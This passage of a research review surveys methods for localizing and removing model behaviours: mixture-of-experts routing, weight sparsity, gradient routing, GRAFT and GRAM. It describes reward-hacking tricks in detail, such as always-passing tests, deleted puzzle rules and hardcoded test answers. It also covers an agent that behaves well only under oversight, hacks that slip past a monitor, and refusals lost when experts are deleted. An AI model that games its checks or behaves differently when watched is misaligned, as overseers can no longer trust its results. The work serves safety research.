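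The training changed only the router and left the layer-2 expert's weights as they were, although the ablation test suggests that the failure is in that expert. Deleting the expert would remove most of the behaviour, but it would also remove whatever useful work the expert does and leave the altered router in place. Restoring the old router would remove the failure completely, but a developer who assumes that failures are contained in experts would not look there.

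This result comes from one small model, and the researchers produced the behaviour on purpose. It shows that a router can carry a failure, but not how often one would after ordinary training.

### When safety behaviour depends on a few experts

Separation can also make safety behaviour easier to lose. If only a few experts carry a behaviour, deleting them removes it, whether it is a failure or the model's refusals. *SAFEx*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, introduced the term "positional vulnerability" for this dependence of safety behaviour on particular experts. Developers routinely delete little-used experts to save memory, which could remove refusals by accident, as could a containment scheme that cuts out experts.

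In *MESA*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) found signs that safety behaviour is concentrated in a few experts in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Harmful requests activated a narrower set of experts than ordinary requests did. In most tests, the models' safety behaviour weakened more when the researchers switched off the experts used most for harmful requests than when they switched off the same number at random. On difficult requests, however, switching off random experts also badly weakened Qwen3's safety behaviour, so that behaviour can't depend on those few experts alone.

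The experts most active on safety data and those most active on programming problems overlapped by less than 7%. This fits the suggestion that MoE models protect refusals from training on other skills by routing those skills to different experts. However, Engmann and colleagues give good reason not to infer an expert's importance from routing statistics like this one.

Two groups have proposed remedies, and their methods pull in different directions. The first, RASA, starts from a suspicion about ordinary safety training: that it may teach the router to avoid unsafe experts and leave those experts as they were. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tested this by giving OLMoE ordinary safety training and then making it use its original routing. They did this on three sets of harmful requests and measured the share of harmless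 answers:

| Test set | Original model | Ordinary safety training | The same, with original routing | RASA | The same, with original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Second | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On the first set, ordinary training had raised the share of harmless answers by 52 percentage points, but only 14 remained after the model returned to its original routing. On the other two sets, between 40% and 50% of the gain remained. So a large part of the improvement depended on the new routes.

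RASA trains only the experts that run more often on harmful requests the model answers than on similar requests it refuses, about 10–15% of the experts in each layer. It keeps the router fixed during this step and adjusts it slightly afterwards. Almost all of the gain remains when the original routing is restored, partly because RASA is designed to train the experts under fixed routing and change the router very little.

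In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues restored the selected experts' old weights, and the share of harmless answers fell from 1.00 to 0.31. Restoring random experts instead left the share at 0.92. But RASA had trained only selected experts, so most of the random ones had never changed and restoring them could do little. The experiment confirms where RASA stored the new behaviour, but the model may have kept its refusals elsewhere before that training.

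In the more informative reverse experiment, Liang and colleagues copied only the retrained experts into the original model, and harmless answers rose from 0.10 to 0.74. The attention layers and the router were unchanged, so these experts alone produced about 70% of the gain. Refusing is a disposition, and here most of it was in a set of experts that the researchers could move from one model to another. If the same is true of bad dispositions, a developer could in principle train one into a chosen set of experts and then remove it. However, the separation came from restricting the training, not from sparse routing.

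RASA also made the models refuse more harmless requests. Qwen3 refused 5% of them before RASA and as much as 24% after, compared with at least 50% after ordinary safety training. In long conversations with persistent attempts to get harmful answers, even an extended version of RASA failed about half the time.

MESA takes the opposite approach and spreads safety behaviour over more experts. Sun and colleagues avoid training the experts that already handle most harmful requests, since these have little left to learn. They also avoid the least-used experts, because even small changes to those damaged the model's general abilities. Most of the safety training goes to experts in between, and the router learns to send harmful requests to them while treating other requests as before. The table gives the percentage of safe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of difficult harmful requests, and of correct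 answers on the GSM8K school mathematics problems:

| Model | Training | Safe answers | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | none | 43.4 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | ordinary fine-tuning | 77.7 | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | reinforcement learning | 44.1 | 59.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | MESA | 90.9 | 66.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | none | 75.3 | 96.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | ordinary fine-tuning | 95.0 | 65.6 |
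| Qwen3-30B-A3B | reinforcement learning | 94.4 | 96.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MESA | 97.7 | 96.4 |

Sun and colleagues say mathematics collapsed after ordinary fine-tuning because that method treats an MoE model as if it were dense and overwrites the experts' specialisations. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reinforcement learning in the table also trained the full model and preserved its mathematical ability. MESA lowered Qwen3's scores by about six points on one programming test and by four to five on a set of hard science questions. But in most tests, the models trained with MESA kept more of their safety behaviour than the originals when the researchers switched off experts.

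MESA works by making safety behaviour less modular. After the training, experts that handle programming problems played a larger part in refusing harmful requests about code. Spreading a behaviour across experts suits those that developers want to keep, since the behaviour should survive the loss of any one part. Containment requires concentrating the behaviours they may want to remove. Greater sparsity throughout a model can't do both, so developers have to decide which behaviours to concentrate and which to spread.

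### Sparse weights instead of sparse routing

Researchers at OpenAI made a model's parts much more separate by making its weights sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

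The method applies to attention and the embeddings as well as the feed-forward layers, and each neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream. It therefore limits sharing in places where the experts in an MoE model can't.

Gao and colleagues gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task they looked for the smallest set of neurons and connections, called a circuit, that could do the task with everything else held at its average activity. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than in dense models that predicted code equally well. Switching off just the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

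One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. A neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects which kind it is. Later, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its kind to the end of the string. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

The researchers understood another circuit well enough to predict its mistakes. The circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier text. A very long list should dilute this signal, and the model did close such lists wrongly, as did dense models of similar ability.

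Small circuits aren't necessarily isolated from the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. The bracket counter's six main channels have 283 connections. Gao and colleagues also found that some nodes still take part in several tasks, especially in the more complex circuits. Deleting one of these circuits might therefore damage other abilities, but the experiment measured only the harm to the circuit's own task. It also didn't test whether further training on one task would leave the others unaffected, which containment requires.

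Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed total size, making the weights sparser also makes the model worse at predicting text, though increasing the total size improves both ability and the clarity of the circuits. The researchers have not kept the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters, roughly a thousandth of the number Command A+ uses on a single token. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones, and suggest combining sparse weights with experts to reduce the computation needed.

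In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) switched off single surviving weights in the feed-forward layers and noted which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if it accounted for at least three quarters of the weight's effect on text the language model hadn't seen, and if the weight had little effect anywhere else. Because of the second requirement, the test roughly measures whether a weight has a single job.

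In the OpenAI model, 15% of the non-zero weights passed reliably. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also compared a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories. The pass rate was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one, so sparse weights seem to produce more parts with one describable job. Many of the weights that failed have almost no effect on the output, which makes any rule for them hard to verify. But even among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, only about a quarter passed.

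## Gradient routing: deciding in training where a lesson is stored

RASA could move refusals into another model because it had restricted which experts learned from the safety data. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method based entirely on this kind of restriction, in which developers choose which parameters learn from each piece of training data. The network can be an ordinary dense one that runs in full on every token.

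### One update, step by step

The procedure has five steps:

1. Label the training data, for example as "biology" or "other".
2. Assign each label a mask, a list of numbers in which 1 lets a parameter learn and 0 stops it.
3. Run the whole network on the data and compute the error as usual.
4. Multiply the gradient by the mask before updating the parameters.
5. After training, delete the parameters that were set aside for the unwanted data.

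In its simplest form, the update for a training example $z$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\; m(z) \odot \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m(z)$ is the mask and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry.

Suppose a network has two weights, $a$ and $b$, and its output for an input $x$ is $\hat y = ax + bx$. The developer plans to keep $a$ and delete $b$. Both weights start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. The error is $L = \tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$, so its derivative with respect to each weight is $(\hat y - y)x$. An unwanted training example has input $x = 1$ and target $y = 1$. The output is 0, so both derivatives are −1.

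Ordinary training raises both weights to 0.5. The network now gives the unwanted answer, and deleting $b$ removes only half of it. With the mask $(0, 1)$, $a$ stays at 0 and $b$ rises to 0.5. A second pass over the example raises $b$ to 0.75. Deleting $b$ then removes the whole lesson and returns the output to 0.

Cloud and colleagues apply their masks earlier in the calculation. Training works out derivatives backwards from the error, passing from each component $u$ to the components $v$ that feed it. Their version multiplies every such link by a weight $\alpha$ that depends on the example:

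$$\frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial v} = \sum_{u} \alpha^i_{(v,u)}\, \frac{\tilde\partial L(z_i)}{\tilde\partial u}\, \frac{\partial u(z_i)}{\partial v}$$

If every $\alpha$ is 1, this is ordinary training. An $\alpha$ of 0 stops everything upstream from learning through that link. Neither value changes the network's output for the example, because $\alpha$ affects only the backward calculation.

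### Absorption

Gradient routing is useful mainly when developers can't label every example of a failure, because otherwise they could delete the examples and train on the rest. A classifier will miss some insecure code, and nobody knows how to label every sentence that teaches a model to flatter. Unlabelled examples update all the parameters, so the model could still learn the failure in the part that the developer means to keep. Containment therefore depends on an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. When they route only some of the relevant data, much of what the model learns from the rest also ends up in the removable part.

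The two-weight network shows one way this can happen. Suppose $a = 0$ and $b = 0.75$, and both weights learn from another unwanted example because it has no label. The removable weight, $b$, already brings the output to 0.75, which leaves little error for $a$ to correct. Both derivatives are −0.25, and $a$ rises only to 0.125. If the developer had filtered out the labelled examples instead, $b$ would still be 0 and the same unlabelled example would have raised $a$ to 0.5.

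Absorption only works if the removable part runs on the unlabelled data. If $b$ were an expert that a router skipped on that example, the output would be 0 and $a$ would rise to 0.5, just as it would have without the earlier routing. Sparse activation can therefore interfere with absorption.

Cloud and colleagues saw this in a 28-million-parameter transformer they trained on simple children's stories. They wanted to remove its ability to predict stories that mention a forest, tree or woodland, which made up 20% of the data. They added neurons to some layers, routed selected tokens from the labelled forest stories to them, deleted the neurons after training, and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. Whenever some forest stories had no label, gradient routing removed more of the ability than filtering out the labelled stories did, even after retraining on 64 forest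 stories. It also made the model worse at predicting the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of routed data.

A comparison model had two separate experts, one for the labelled forest stories and one for everything else, and ran only one of them on each story. Unless every forest story had a label, deleting the forest expert made the model *better* at predicting forest stories. The remaining expert had trained on the unlabelled forest stories and on far more text overall. An MoE model might avoid this problem if its removable expert ran on every token, but that would make the layer less sparse.

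Absorption can also extend to kinds of data that were not labeled. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed only the token "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

Their largest model had 700 million parameters. They routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons initially raised the error on general text more (by 1.94 nats) than the error on virology (1.69), which is a poor result by the ablation test. The researchers then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and tried to restore its virology knowledge by retraining it on two virology examples. The error on virology stayed at least 0.18 nats above its original level (about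 20% in perplexity), compared with 0.03 nats (about 3%) for general text. Leaving out the 20 routed tokens hardly changed the virology figure, so the model had lost more than those words.

### A behaviour in a grid world

The reinforcement-learning experiment matters most for containment because it localizes a behaviour. An agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid that contains a diamond and a ghost, and an episode ends when it reaches either. It should go to the diamond, but the reward differs between the two only when the square it reaches is under oversight. Because the agent can see which squares are under oversight, it can learn to behave well on those squares and not on others.

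In ordinary training, Cloud and colleagues gave the agent −1 for reaching a ghost under oversight and +1 for reaching any other final square. The agent learned to avoid ghosts under oversight, but without oversight it walked to a ghost when one was nearer than the diamond.

For gradient routing, the researchers rewarded both squares equally and gave the agent two experts, with a gate that mixed their outputs. Episodes that ended on a diamond under oversight updated only the diamond expert and the gate, which learned to favour that expert. Episodes that ended on a ghost under oversight trained the ghost expert in the same way, and all other episodes updated the whole network. After training, the researchers set the gate to use only the diamond expert.

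With 5% of squares under oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30%. Even at 1%, it did better than they did. Training only on episodes with a known outcome failed to teach the best route whenever oversight was below 40%. The routed agent almost never sought out a ghost, though it still walked into one that lay on the shortest path to the diamond.

The paper distinguishes a capability, the processing that a behaviour requires, from a disposition, the processing that decides whether the behaviour occurs. Here, finding a path is a capability and preferring diamonds is a disposition. Each expert sees the whole grid and can learn its own way of finding paths, so deleting the ghost expert may remove a disposition together with a spare copy of the capability. This makes the separation less impressive, because a language model has no room for a second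 copy of everything it knows. The evidence is also early and comes from a toy problem, with a network of only 273,000 parameters.

### Measuring the leak

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and measured how much of the unlabelled data gets past it. In the original version, blocking a gradient at one neuron also changes what earlier layers learn, since their gradients have to pass through that neuron. Selective gradient masking (SGTM) computes every gradient normally and sets the unwanted ones to zero just before the update. It treats data in three ways:

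| Training data | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | the whole network | the removable part |
| Labelled as wanted | everything except the removable part | everything except the removable part |
| Unlabelled | the whole network | the whole network |

Training on the wanted data prepares the model for the deletion, because it practises working without the removable part.

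In one experiment, a model with 64 million parameters learned from stories in English and Spanish, and the goal was to remove its knowledge of Spanish. The removable part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. Unlike schemes based on experts, this method covers attention as well as feed-forward neurons.

Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of 965,000 to 144 million, about 0.7%, the leakage. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. With up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2%, and it fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

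That trend is encouraging but covers a very small range of sizes. Spanish is also an easy case because it has many tokens of its own, whereas deceptive text uses the same words and grammar as honest text. Languages seem to separate more easily than skills do, as the Arabic experts in Command A+ suggested.

To see why so little leaked, Shilov and colleagues measured how large an update each language would cause without masks. Spanish text mainly changed the removable part, probably because neurons specialised in Spanish respond more strongly to it. But both languages caused updates of similar size in the remaining parameters. As the researchers acknowledge, the size of the updates can't fully account for the low leakage, and their direction probably matters too.

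A more realistic experiment used a model with 254 million parameters and 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Biology articles, 3.7% of the text, were the unwanted data. The comparison models were trained on text filtered in one of two ways. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The table expresses each model's prediction error as lost training computation. A loss of 38% means that an ordinary model would have reached the same error with 38% less training.

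| Method | Loss on biology | Loss on neighbouring subjects | Loss on general subjects | Biology tokens needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% | 92 million |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5–6% | 92 million |

(The negative losses are gains, which arise because the filtered models spent the same computation on a smaller range of subjects.)

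The last column gives the amount of biology text it took to retrain each model to an ordinary model's level in biology. After a standard unlearning method that scrambles a trained model's representations of biology, retraining took only 13 million tokens, a seventh as many as after SGTM. So SGTM's deletion removed the knowledge about as thoroughly as never training on it, whereas the unlearning method mostly hid it.

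These results all measure prediction error in small dense models. Shilov and colleagues didn't test whether the models could answer questions about biology, and they expect a user could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. Later work applies the approach at a larger scale in GRAM, a language model pretrained with removable modules.

### Reward hacking as the routed lesson

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested gradient routing on a disposition rather than on knowledge such as biology. They chose reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. Their method, GRAFT, freezes a trained model and adds two small sets of neurons to every feed-forward layer, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor flags some of the hacks. A flagged answer updates only the removable neurons, at double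 strength, and any other answer updates both sets. The monitor never changes the reward, so the model gains nothing by hiding its hacks from the monitor.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, a dense model, on number puzzles. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and code to test it. It could cheat by writing a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first trick. Without any safeguard, the model learned to use that trick most of the time. When Ward and colleagues penalised it for flagged answers, it stopped using that trick but removed the single-use rule in about 26% of its answers, which a developer relying on the monitor would have missed.

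With GRAFT, the model used the always-passing test in up to 38% of answers during training. After the deletion, hacks of all kinds fell to 1.6%, below the 4.7% at the start, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. Without routing, the same two sets of neurons still left a hack rate of about 22% after the deletion, so the extra neurons alone can't explain the result.

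Ward and colleagues also gave the trained model programming problems in a similar format. Before the deletion, it wrote the expected test answers directly into its code far more often than the original model did, a trick the number puzzles had not allowed. Its overall hack rate was 39.6%, compared with 11.5% for the original model, and fell to 9.9% after the deletion. The removable neurons had apparently learned something broader than one trick, and deleting them removed it. The model therefore did badly on the spread test of containment but well on the ablation test. The broader habit depended on the format, however. In four of five versions with a less familiar prompt, the hack rate was within about two percentage points of the original model's even before the deletion.

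This isn't yet evidence of absorption, because there was little unlabelled misbehaviour to absorb. The unflagged tricks hardly appeared during the puzzle training, since a model that already earns full reward with one trick gains little from discovering others.

Six toy tasks with the 135-million-parameter model SmolLM2 provide a better test because unflagged hacks occurred throughout training in some of them. In one task, the model earned extra reward for words such as "actually" and "indeed", but the monitor did not flag "indeed". Penalties taught the model to say "indeed" all the time, while GRAFT removed nearly all of the padding. But the result can depend on which hacks the monitor flags. When the researchers swapped the flagged and unflagged words in an addition task, the model still hacked about 60% of the time after the deletion.

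Ward and colleagues offer two explanations for cases where unflagged hacks occur. The first is that the removable neurons may already make those hacks likely, which leaves little to learn, as in the two-weight network. They call this inoculation and reserve "absorption" for the second, in which the removable neurons receive a larger share of each update. They consider their evidence for absorption weak, because in exploratory tests the updates differed less clearly between parts of the network than Shilov and colleagues had found. They also found that LoRA adapters separate behaviour less well than added neurons do. Two adapters that modify the same weights tend to receive similar updates from unlabelled data, as $a$ and $b$ do.

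In a larger experiment, Qwen3-32B was trained on records of other models doing programming tasks. Half of the records contained hacks, and a fifth of those were labeled. Ward and colleagues then told each model to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never did, while the original model and a copy trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated about 30% of the time. Without the instruction, most methods had hack rates below 5%, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

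The zero comes from one training run, and a true rate as high as 3% is consistent with no cases in 99. Zero is also lower than containment alone would predict, because a model that had only lost the lesson should have cheated about as often as the one that never saw the hacks. The training may have pushed the remaining neurons away from cheating, which is a different effect from keeping the lesson out of them.

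### A removable part for emergent misalignment

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, applied a related method to emergent misalignment. They first trained a LoRA adapter only on the unwanted trait, then froze it and left it attached while a second adapter learned the actual task from data that also contained the trait. Because the frozen adapter already produces the bad behaviour, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. Afterwards they discarded the first adapter. The method needs examples of the trait, but no labels on the task data.

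In one test, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. They wanted it to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. They had already trained the first adapter on 5,000 ordinary conversations rewritten to include egregious misalignment. After they discarded that adapter, the model answered in French about as reliably as one trained with inoculation prompting (instructions to misbehave that are used in training and dropped afterwards), but it was less misaligned. Training an adapter on general malice reduced what the model picked up from bad sports advice, which fits the idea that different bad lessons strengthen a common persona.

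Across nine setups, the basic version suppressed unwanted traits strongly but lost more of the wanted ones than inoculation prompting did. Variants that kept more of the wanted traits suppressed the unwanted ones less. The uncertainty ranges are too wide to say how much better the adapters are than older methods. Ward and colleagues also tried a frozen adapter of this kind in their 32B experiment, and GRAFT did better than it.

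Neither study applies gradient routing to emergent misalignment. Clarke's *Gradient Routing* describes a project with that aim but gives no results, and there seems to be no published test.

### Entangled capabilities

One objection to gradient routing is that some wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap. Much of the knowledge needed to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and security researchers and criminal hackers use largely the same skills. A mask can control where the shared computation is stored, but deleting that computation will still damage both the wanted and the unwanted task.

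Cloud and colleagues accept this. They claim only that gradient routing plausibly does less damage for a given amount of removal. The Wikipedia results partly support this claim. SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter and did less damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science. But the weak filter damaged those subjects far less than SGTM (7% compared with 38%) and still removed about 95% of the biology, measured in computation. Whether SGTM's trade-off is better depends on how dangerous the last few percent of the biology are. For weapons they could matter a great deal, and a filter's mistakes might matter more in a larger model that learns from fewer examples.

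Cloud and colleagues suggest that dispositions may be easier to separate because the skill can stay in the model. They expect the difficulty to come after the deletion, when the remaining parts must take over situations that the deleted part used to handle and may handle them badly. A developer can repair lost knowledge with more training, as in the virology experiment, but more training could bring a bad disposition back.

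GRAFT deals with this by periodically training the model without its removable neurons, on tasks where it can't hack or where flagged hacks are penalized. Leaving out this step made no significant difference in the number puzzles. Among the six toy tasks, it reduced performance to almost zero in two and below the original model's in another.

Even with that step, the wanted behaviour has to occur during training. In one version of a sorting task, the model could earn reward on some prompts by copying the list unsorted, but it had no way to distinguish those prompts from the rest. It copied every list, so there was too little correct sorting to train either set of neurons, and the model still couldn't sort after the hack was deleted. A penalty on flagged answers did slightly better because it gave the model an incentive to sort.

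## GRAM: a language model pretrained with removable modules

The gradient-routing experiments on language models each set aside one removable part, for virology, Spanish or reward hacking. A developer who wants to contain several lessons needs several parts, and must be able to delete any of them without disrupting the rest. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) built models with several such parts and up to 5 billion parameters, using a method they call GRAM, for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. They work mostly at AE Studio, which ran the project in collaboration with Anthropic.

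GRAM is meant to control access to dual-use knowledge, which can help or harm. Virology, for example, can be used to make vaccines or weapons. A vetted laboratory could get a model with knowledge of virology, and everyone else could get the same model without it. Developers could already do this by training a separate model on filtered data for each group of users, but five versions would require five training runs, whereas GRAM is meant to produce all of them in one.

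### A large core and small modules

*DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) describes the forerunner of GRAM, a language model with one expert in every feed-forward layer for each of eight domains, such as medical papers and court opinions. Each training document went to the expert for its domain. Switching off an expert raised perplexity on its domain from 18.2 to 28.5 on average, close to the 30.6 of a model that had never trained on that domain. But all domains shared the attention layers and embeddings, so Gururangan and colleagues warned that removing an expert doesn't guarantee that the model has forgotten that domain's content.

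A DEMix expert also has to learn the basics of language by itself, which takes more text than a rare subject provides. GRAM therefore has a large feed-forward network in each layer, the core, that runs on all text, and adds a small module for each sensitive domain. If $E_1$ is the core and $E_2, \dots, E_N$ are the modules, the layer computes

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

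where $m_1$ is always 1 and every other $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. In the 800-million-parameter model, the core has 6,400 neurons in each of 24 layers, and each of the four modules adds 640. A module has about 49 million parameters in total. Deleting all four leaves an ordinary dense transformer.

An early abstract of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* called the method a "gradient-routed mixture-of-experts". GRAM is a more accurate name, because the method has no learned router. The label on the data determines which modules run during training, and the developer chooses which ones run afterwards.

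The training rule for the 800-million-parameter model treats each batch (the group of texts behind one update) according to its label:

| Training text | What runs | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| General, 80% of batches | core | core |
| General, 20% of batches | core and one random module | core and that module |
| Virology, half of batches | core and virology module | core and virology module |
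| Virology, other half | core and virology module | virology module only |

The other three domains follow the same rule as virology. Attention and the embeddings are part of the core, so they freeze too.

Training runs a random module on general text because a user may have any module switched on while asking about something unrelated. If modules never ran on general text during training, their output on it would be unpredictable. If the same module always ran, the core would come to depend on it and perform badly after that module was deleted.

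Deleting the module removed nearly as much virology knowledge as filtering did, even though half of the virology batches update the core. The researchers also sampled virology text at about three times its share of the data, so the core should have learned from a typical virology paper about one and a half times. The module was running during all of those updates and probably predicted much of the virology already, which would leave the core little to learn, as in the two-weight network. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a simpler version in which dual-use text never updates the core.

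### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues express prediction error as a share of training. They train an ordinary dense model, the baseline, on all the data and fit a curve $L(s)$ to its error after $s$ training steps. Then they find the step at which the baseline had the same error as the model under test. The compute ratio is that step divided by the baseline's final step:

$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{model}})}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{baseline}})}, \qquad L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

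Suppose that $s_0 = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, and that the baseline finishes 20,000 steps with an error of 3.0 nats on virology, while a model with its virology module deleted has an error of 3.2. The constant $A$ cancels, so the ratio is $(3.0/3.2)^{10} \approx 0.52$. The baseline reached 3.2 nats after about 10,500 steps, and the rest of its training lowered its error by only 0.2 nats, which reduced perplexity by about 18%. A ratio of one half therefore doesn't mean that the model has lost half of its knowledge.

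A ratio of 1 matches the baseline, and a model that learned more than the baseline can score above 1. Ideally, a model would score at least 1 on everything it keeps and 0 on what it loses. General text teaches something about nearly every subject, so the realistic target for removal is the score of a model trained on filtered data.

### Children's stories and dual-use science

The first experiment trained a model with 26 million parameters on two million synthetic children's stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions each got a module. Stories on the other 44 topics formed the general data.

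GRAM averaged a compute ratio of 0.77 on topics whose modules were off, and models trained on filtered stories averaged 0.78 on the topics removed from their training data. On the topics they kept, the ratios were 0.95 for GRAM and 0.96 for the filtered models. One test story began with a boy, Samuel, waking to a whirring sound outside his home. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off. DEMix scored only 0.25 on general stories because its experts for rare topics had too little data to learn from.

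Experiments on the same stories show what each part of the training rule contributes. When no random module ran on general text, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module switched on. When one always ran, the core's score alone fell to 0.79. Freezing the core on all labelled text made removal more thorough (0.69 on removed topics) but lowered the score on kept topics to 0.88. With no freezing, scores rose to 1.04 on kept topics and 0.89 on removed ones. Developers can therefore choose how strongly to isolate topics, but stronger isolation reduces the model's performance on the topics they keep.

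The second, more realistic experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general data included ordinary arXiv papers, which made the modules less likely to learn only the format of a scientific paper.

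Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. Filtering trains five separate models, one on general data alone and four with a single domain added. The LoRA method trains one model on general data, freezes it and trains an adapter for each domain. The third, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that further trains the finished baseline until its predictions on unwanted text are as uncertain as possible. To see whether the removed knowledge would return, the researchers then trained every model on half a million tokens from each removed domain. Roland and colleagues report these average compute ratios:

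| Method | General text | Kept domains | Removed domains | Removed, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt appears to remove the most knowledge, but nearly all of it came back. Slightly more came back with GRAM than with filtering, though far less than with MaxEnt. The adapters did at least as well as GRAM on three of the four measures, so this experiment gives little reason to prefer GRAM to a filtered model with adapters when all the data has labels.

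GRAM's lead over filtering on kept domains is hard to interpret. Roland and colleagues attribute it to transfer between domains, since each filtered model trained on at most one of the four. But GRAM also trained on each domain three or four times as often as usual, which should help by itself.

The ratios behind the average for removed domains vary widely. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp has its own syntax and little other text resembles it, whereas cybersecurity papers have much in common with the code and computer science papers in the general data, so a model without the cybersecurity module can still predict them fairly well. This same problem of entangled capabilities limits filtering as much as it limits GRAM.

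### Seven sizes

In the third experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes, using about 20 tokens of general text per parameter and 1% as much dual-use text. In the table, virology stays on and the other three domains are off. The last column compares the half-million tokens of further training with the amount of original training text from that domain, calculated from the published data sizes.

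| Parameters | Removed, filtering | Removed, GRAM | After further training, filtering | After further training, GRAM | Further training as share of domain text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 22% |
| 100 million | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10% |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 5% |
| 400 million | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 2.6% |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 1.3% |
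| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.5% |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.2% |

GRAM and the adapters both stay close to filtering at every model size. This is much better evidence than a result from a single small model, although the results for the two largest sizes come from one run each.

The attacker's budget stayed the same while the original training data grew a hundredfold, so the attack became weaker relative to the original training. This makes the growing resistance to further training less impressive. The experiment didn't test an attacker whose budget grew with the model. Such an attacker might recover just as much from a large model as from a small one.

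Larger models also know more about the removed domains in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues point out. The 5-billion-parameter baseline used about 39 times as much computation as the 800-million-parameter one, so a ratio of 0.42 corresponds to roughly 16 times the computation of the smaller run. The large model without its modules probably predicts nuclear physics papers better than the small model does with every module on. A falling compute ratio shows that deletion sets a model further back relative to its potential, but the danger from misuse depends on what the model can still do.

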